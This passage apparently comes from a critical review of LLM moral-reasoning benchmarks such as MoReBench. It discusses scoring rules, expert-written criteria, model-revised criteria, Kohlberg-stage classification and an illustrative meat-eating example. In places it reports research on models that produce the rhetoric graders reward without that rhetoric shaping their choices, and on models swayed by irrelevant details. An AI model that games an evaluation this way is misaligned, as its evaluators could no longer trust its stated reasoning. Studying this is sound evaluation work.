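| Harmless outcome | 81.1% | 85.1% |
| Overall score | 55.0 | 72.3 |

The models were worst at explaining how competing considerations fit together. They did best at avoiding harm, partly because an answer can do that by giving little advice.

Final answers seem a better guide to a model's reasoning than the thinking traces Chiu and colleagues emphasize, since companies often release only a summary of the trace. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.1 on its traces and 74.3 on its final answers, so the low trace score probably doesn't reflect poor reasoning.

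More capable models didn't clearly do better. The largest model never scored highest in its family on thinking traces, though the largest Claude and Qwen models did on final answers. Final-answer scores correlated with four other measures, including tests of mathematics and coding, at between −0.12 and 0.43. With only 14 models, a correlation of 0.43 could reflect chance or a real, moderate relationship. The results neither support nor refute the claim that moral reasoning improves with general capability.

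Longer answers have more chances to meet criteria, so a second version of the score is the first multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average answer length in characters. This formula inflates the scores of very short answers. In the climbing case, a bare recommendation earns 9 of the 51 points, or 18%. A model that always earned that score with 100-character answers would get a corrected score of about 176 on a scale meant to end at 100.

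The benchmark has a separate set of 150 scenarios in which the model has to reason according to a named theory. The table gives average scores for final answers.

| Theory | What makes an act right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | It follows a principle that everyone could act on | 77.4 |
| Benthamite act utilitarianism | It produces the most well-being overall | 76.0 |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | A person of good character would do it | 73.5 |
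| Scanlonian contractualism | It fits principles that nobody could reasonably reject | 73.1 |
| Gauthierian contractarianism | It fits rules that self-interested bargainers would accept | 68.8 |

Experts can more easily agree on the correct answers on these scenarios, because a utilitarian can say what Kant's theory implies without accepting it. But this also means the scenarios test a model's understanding of moral theories rather than the quality of its own judgment, so an error theorist, who thinks no moral claims are true, could get full marks.

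### Whether the models or the criteria were at fault

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the benchmark makes models look worse than they are, because an open question about a dilemma doesn't ask for every relevant consideration and a good answer usually leaves some out. They therefore had models write criteria, as the experts had done, and checked how many of the experts' points the models included.

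On 100 scenarios, lists by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84% to 89% of the experts' criteria by weight. The same models' ordinary answers scored only 68 to 72. So the models can apparently identify many considerations that they don't mention when they answer.

The coverage measure may be too lenient. Mistral 7B, a small model, covered 86%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A list of generic criteria could match many specific ones while barely addressing the case. Researchers could check this by scoring lists that models wrote for a different scenario. If those also covered more than half of the experts' points, much of the credit would be for generic advice.

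Adding up the results for 11 models, Zhu and Lazar also found 5,748 points that appeared only in the models' lists and 2,542 only in the experts'. But 45% of the models' extra points were about practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting both sides fairly or suggesting next steps. They acknowledge that some philosophers wouldn't count such points as moral considerations.

Their finding about the experts' criteria is more damaging to the benchmark. They had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 public criteria against the rule that most good answers should meet each one. It proposed new wording for those that failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, which altered 44% of the criteria. One criterion originally required the answer to explain that refusing medication leaves the user's therapist without a clear way forward, but the new version requires only that it address the practical implications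 of declining medication. Under the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The original criterion seems too narrow, since a good answer needn't mention the therapist's difficulties. But models made all of these changes, and no philosopher checked them. The new wording also makes the criteria much easier to meet. Five models that Zhu and Lazar examined more closely rose from 52–59% to 94–97% on the altered criteria. The reworded criteria therefore hardly distinguish one model from another, and the small model Gemma 3 4B scored within a point of GPT-5.4 overall.

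Zhu and Lazar think that other recent studies have also overstated their evidence that models reason badly about ethics. They point out that nobody can interpret a score of 60% without knowing how people would do on the same task. *MoReBench* includes a small comparison with people. Its philosophers wrote careful answers of about 500 words to 30 scenarios, and these averaged 0.53 to 0.55. If that means 53% to 55%, the philosophers scored lower than every model's final answers, which would support the complaint about narrow criteria. But the printed formula gives scores from −1 to 1, where 0.53 is equivalent to about 77%.

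### Whether a good rationale shows good judgment

Models could also learn to write the reasons graders reward without those reasons affecting their choices. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in more than 600 answers that 13 models gave to six classic dilemmas. They had other models sort the answers into Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following society's rules, to acting on universal principles.

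About 86% of the models' answers were at stage 5 or 6, compared with about 20% for people, and small models did nearly as well as large ones. Some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that seemed to fit a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that models have picked up the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself.

High-stage answers alone are weak evidence that models only imitate moral thought. Professional philosophers would probably also appeal to principles in most of their answers, and nobody would conclude that they were only imitating. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that training may reward the same language that defines the top stages, that no human annotators checked the classifications, and that their study can't establish what causes the pattern.

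A mismatch between reasons and choices would be more worrying, but Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not actions. In his best-known dilemma, a man must decide whether to steal a drug to save his dying wife. People can give principled or selfish reasons for either choice, so it isn't clear what makes a choice low-stage.

Chiu and colleagues tested more directly whether a model's written reasoning affects its choice. When they replaced three models' thinking traces with experts' arguments for the opposite action, the models changed their choices 81% to 92% of the time. When the experts' arguments supported the original choice, the models changed it at most 10% of the time. The written reasoning therefore seems to influence what a model chooses, at least in this setting.

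That is less reassuring about the model's judgment. These were close dilemmas, where it may be reasonable to follow a good argument for either side. A better test would be whether the model rejects a clever argument for something obviously wrong. Models may also write a thorough rationale and still be easily swayed. Zhu and Lazar mention research in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%.

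### How the experts were chosen and how far they agreed

Asking philosophers to grade reasoning still leaves the problem of who enters the profession, and adds the problem of which members are recruited. Chiu and colleagues sought people with a PhD related to moral philosophy or equivalent experience. Of the 53 experts, 64.2% had a doctorate, a category that includes law degrees. The rest had a master's or bachelor's degree and relevant professional experience. About 83% came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and 74% were men.

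The paper doesn't report the experts' religion or moral views, so readers can't check whether the criteria depend on either, as they can for the survey's answer on abortion. Each expert also has much more influence than a survey respondent, since the 1,000 scenarios average about 19 per expert.

The approach assumes that philosophers agree about what a good answer contains, but Chiu and colleagues didn't measure this agreement. The second expert edited the first expert's list instead of writing a separate one, so there are no independent lists to compare.

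They measured how well two experts agreed about which criteria a given answer met, and report a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Another table gives the experts' agreement as a macro-F1 score of 74.9%, which would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.5 if both experts said "yes" equally often. The automated judge got 77.2% on the same measure, so it matched one expert's decisions slightly better than the other expert did.

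Researchers could test the assumption that experts would choose similar criteria by having two of them write separate lists for the same 50 scenarios, then comparing the criteria and weights. If the lists had little in common, a model's score would depend largely on which expert wrote the criteria.

### Whether an abhorrent conclusion can score highly

Chiu and colleagues wanted good arguments for opposite conclusions to receive similar scores. In the 30 scenarios with expert-written answers, one group argued for a randomly chosen option and another group argued for its rival. Their average scores were 0.53 and 0.55. That difference could easily be chance, although a sample this small could miss a gap of several points. But a reasonable person could defend either option in these scenarios, so the experiment didn't test how a skillful argument for something monstrous would score.

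Judging by the scoring rule, such an argument could do well. In the climbing case, an answer loses three of the 51 points for recommending that the team leave Alex behind with Maya, the same as for failing to mention that the research could save lives. An answer that made this recommendation but met every other criterion would score 94%. Across the whole benchmark, negative weights make up about a tenth of the total, so an answer with every listed merit and every listed fault would score about 90%. An answer could also recommend something terrible without losing points if the expert hadn't thought to list it.

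The obvious remedy is to give a score of zero to any answer with a critically detrimental fault, but the experts would then have to agree on which conclusions are unacceptable. Galatolo and colleagues, discussing which moral principles an AI adviser should refuse to work with, note that deciding where to draw the line is itself a moral position. They are right, but this matters mostly for cases near the line. The experts could rule out the worst answers using verdicts that almost everyone accepts, such as the wrongness of killing for recreation, without settling any live dispute.

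### Eating animals under both methods

The examples in *MoReBench* don't include eating animals, so the following criteria are an illustration based on its rules. Suppose a user asks whether it is permissible to keep eating meat.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Considers how much farmed animals suffer | +3 |
| Separates how farms treat animals from whether it is wrong to kill them | +2 |
| Considers whether the user could eat well without meat | +2 |
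| Asks whether one person's choices affect how many animals farmers raise | +2 |
| Gives a clear answer | +3 |
| Explains how the answer follows from the considerations | +3 |
| Recommends a diet that would endanger the user's health | −3 |

The two methods would then mark four possible answers as follows, if the verdict key uses the majority view of all philosophers.

| Model's answer | Verdict key | Criteria |
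|---|---|---|
| Permissible, with all the considerations | Right | 100% |
| Wrong, with all the considerations | Wrong | 100% |
| Permissible, with no reasons | Right | 33% |
| Wrong, with no reasons | Wrong | 33% |

An answer key based on philosophers' verdicts doesn't measure the quality of a model's reasoning. It gives full marks to a model that says eating meat is permissible because animals feel nothing, and none to a careful argument for the opposite verdict that most applied ethicists would accept. Criteria for grading reasoning distinguish these two answers, but when careful answers disagree, the criteria can't show which is correct. If eating meat is seriously wrong, a model could get a perfect score on the criteria while telling millions of people that it is fine.

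The rule against controversial claims also removes some of the most important criteria. The second expert would probably have to delete a criterion that the answer recognize that an animal's pain matters as much as similar human pain, because many philosophers reject that claim. If the claim is true, the list leaves out perhaps the strongest reason against eating meat.

Disagreement about meat can also affect scores through the weights experts give the criteria. An answer that meets every criterion except the two about how animals suffer and die scores 72%. If the expert considered animal suffering only slightly important and gave it a weight of +1, the same answer would score 81%.
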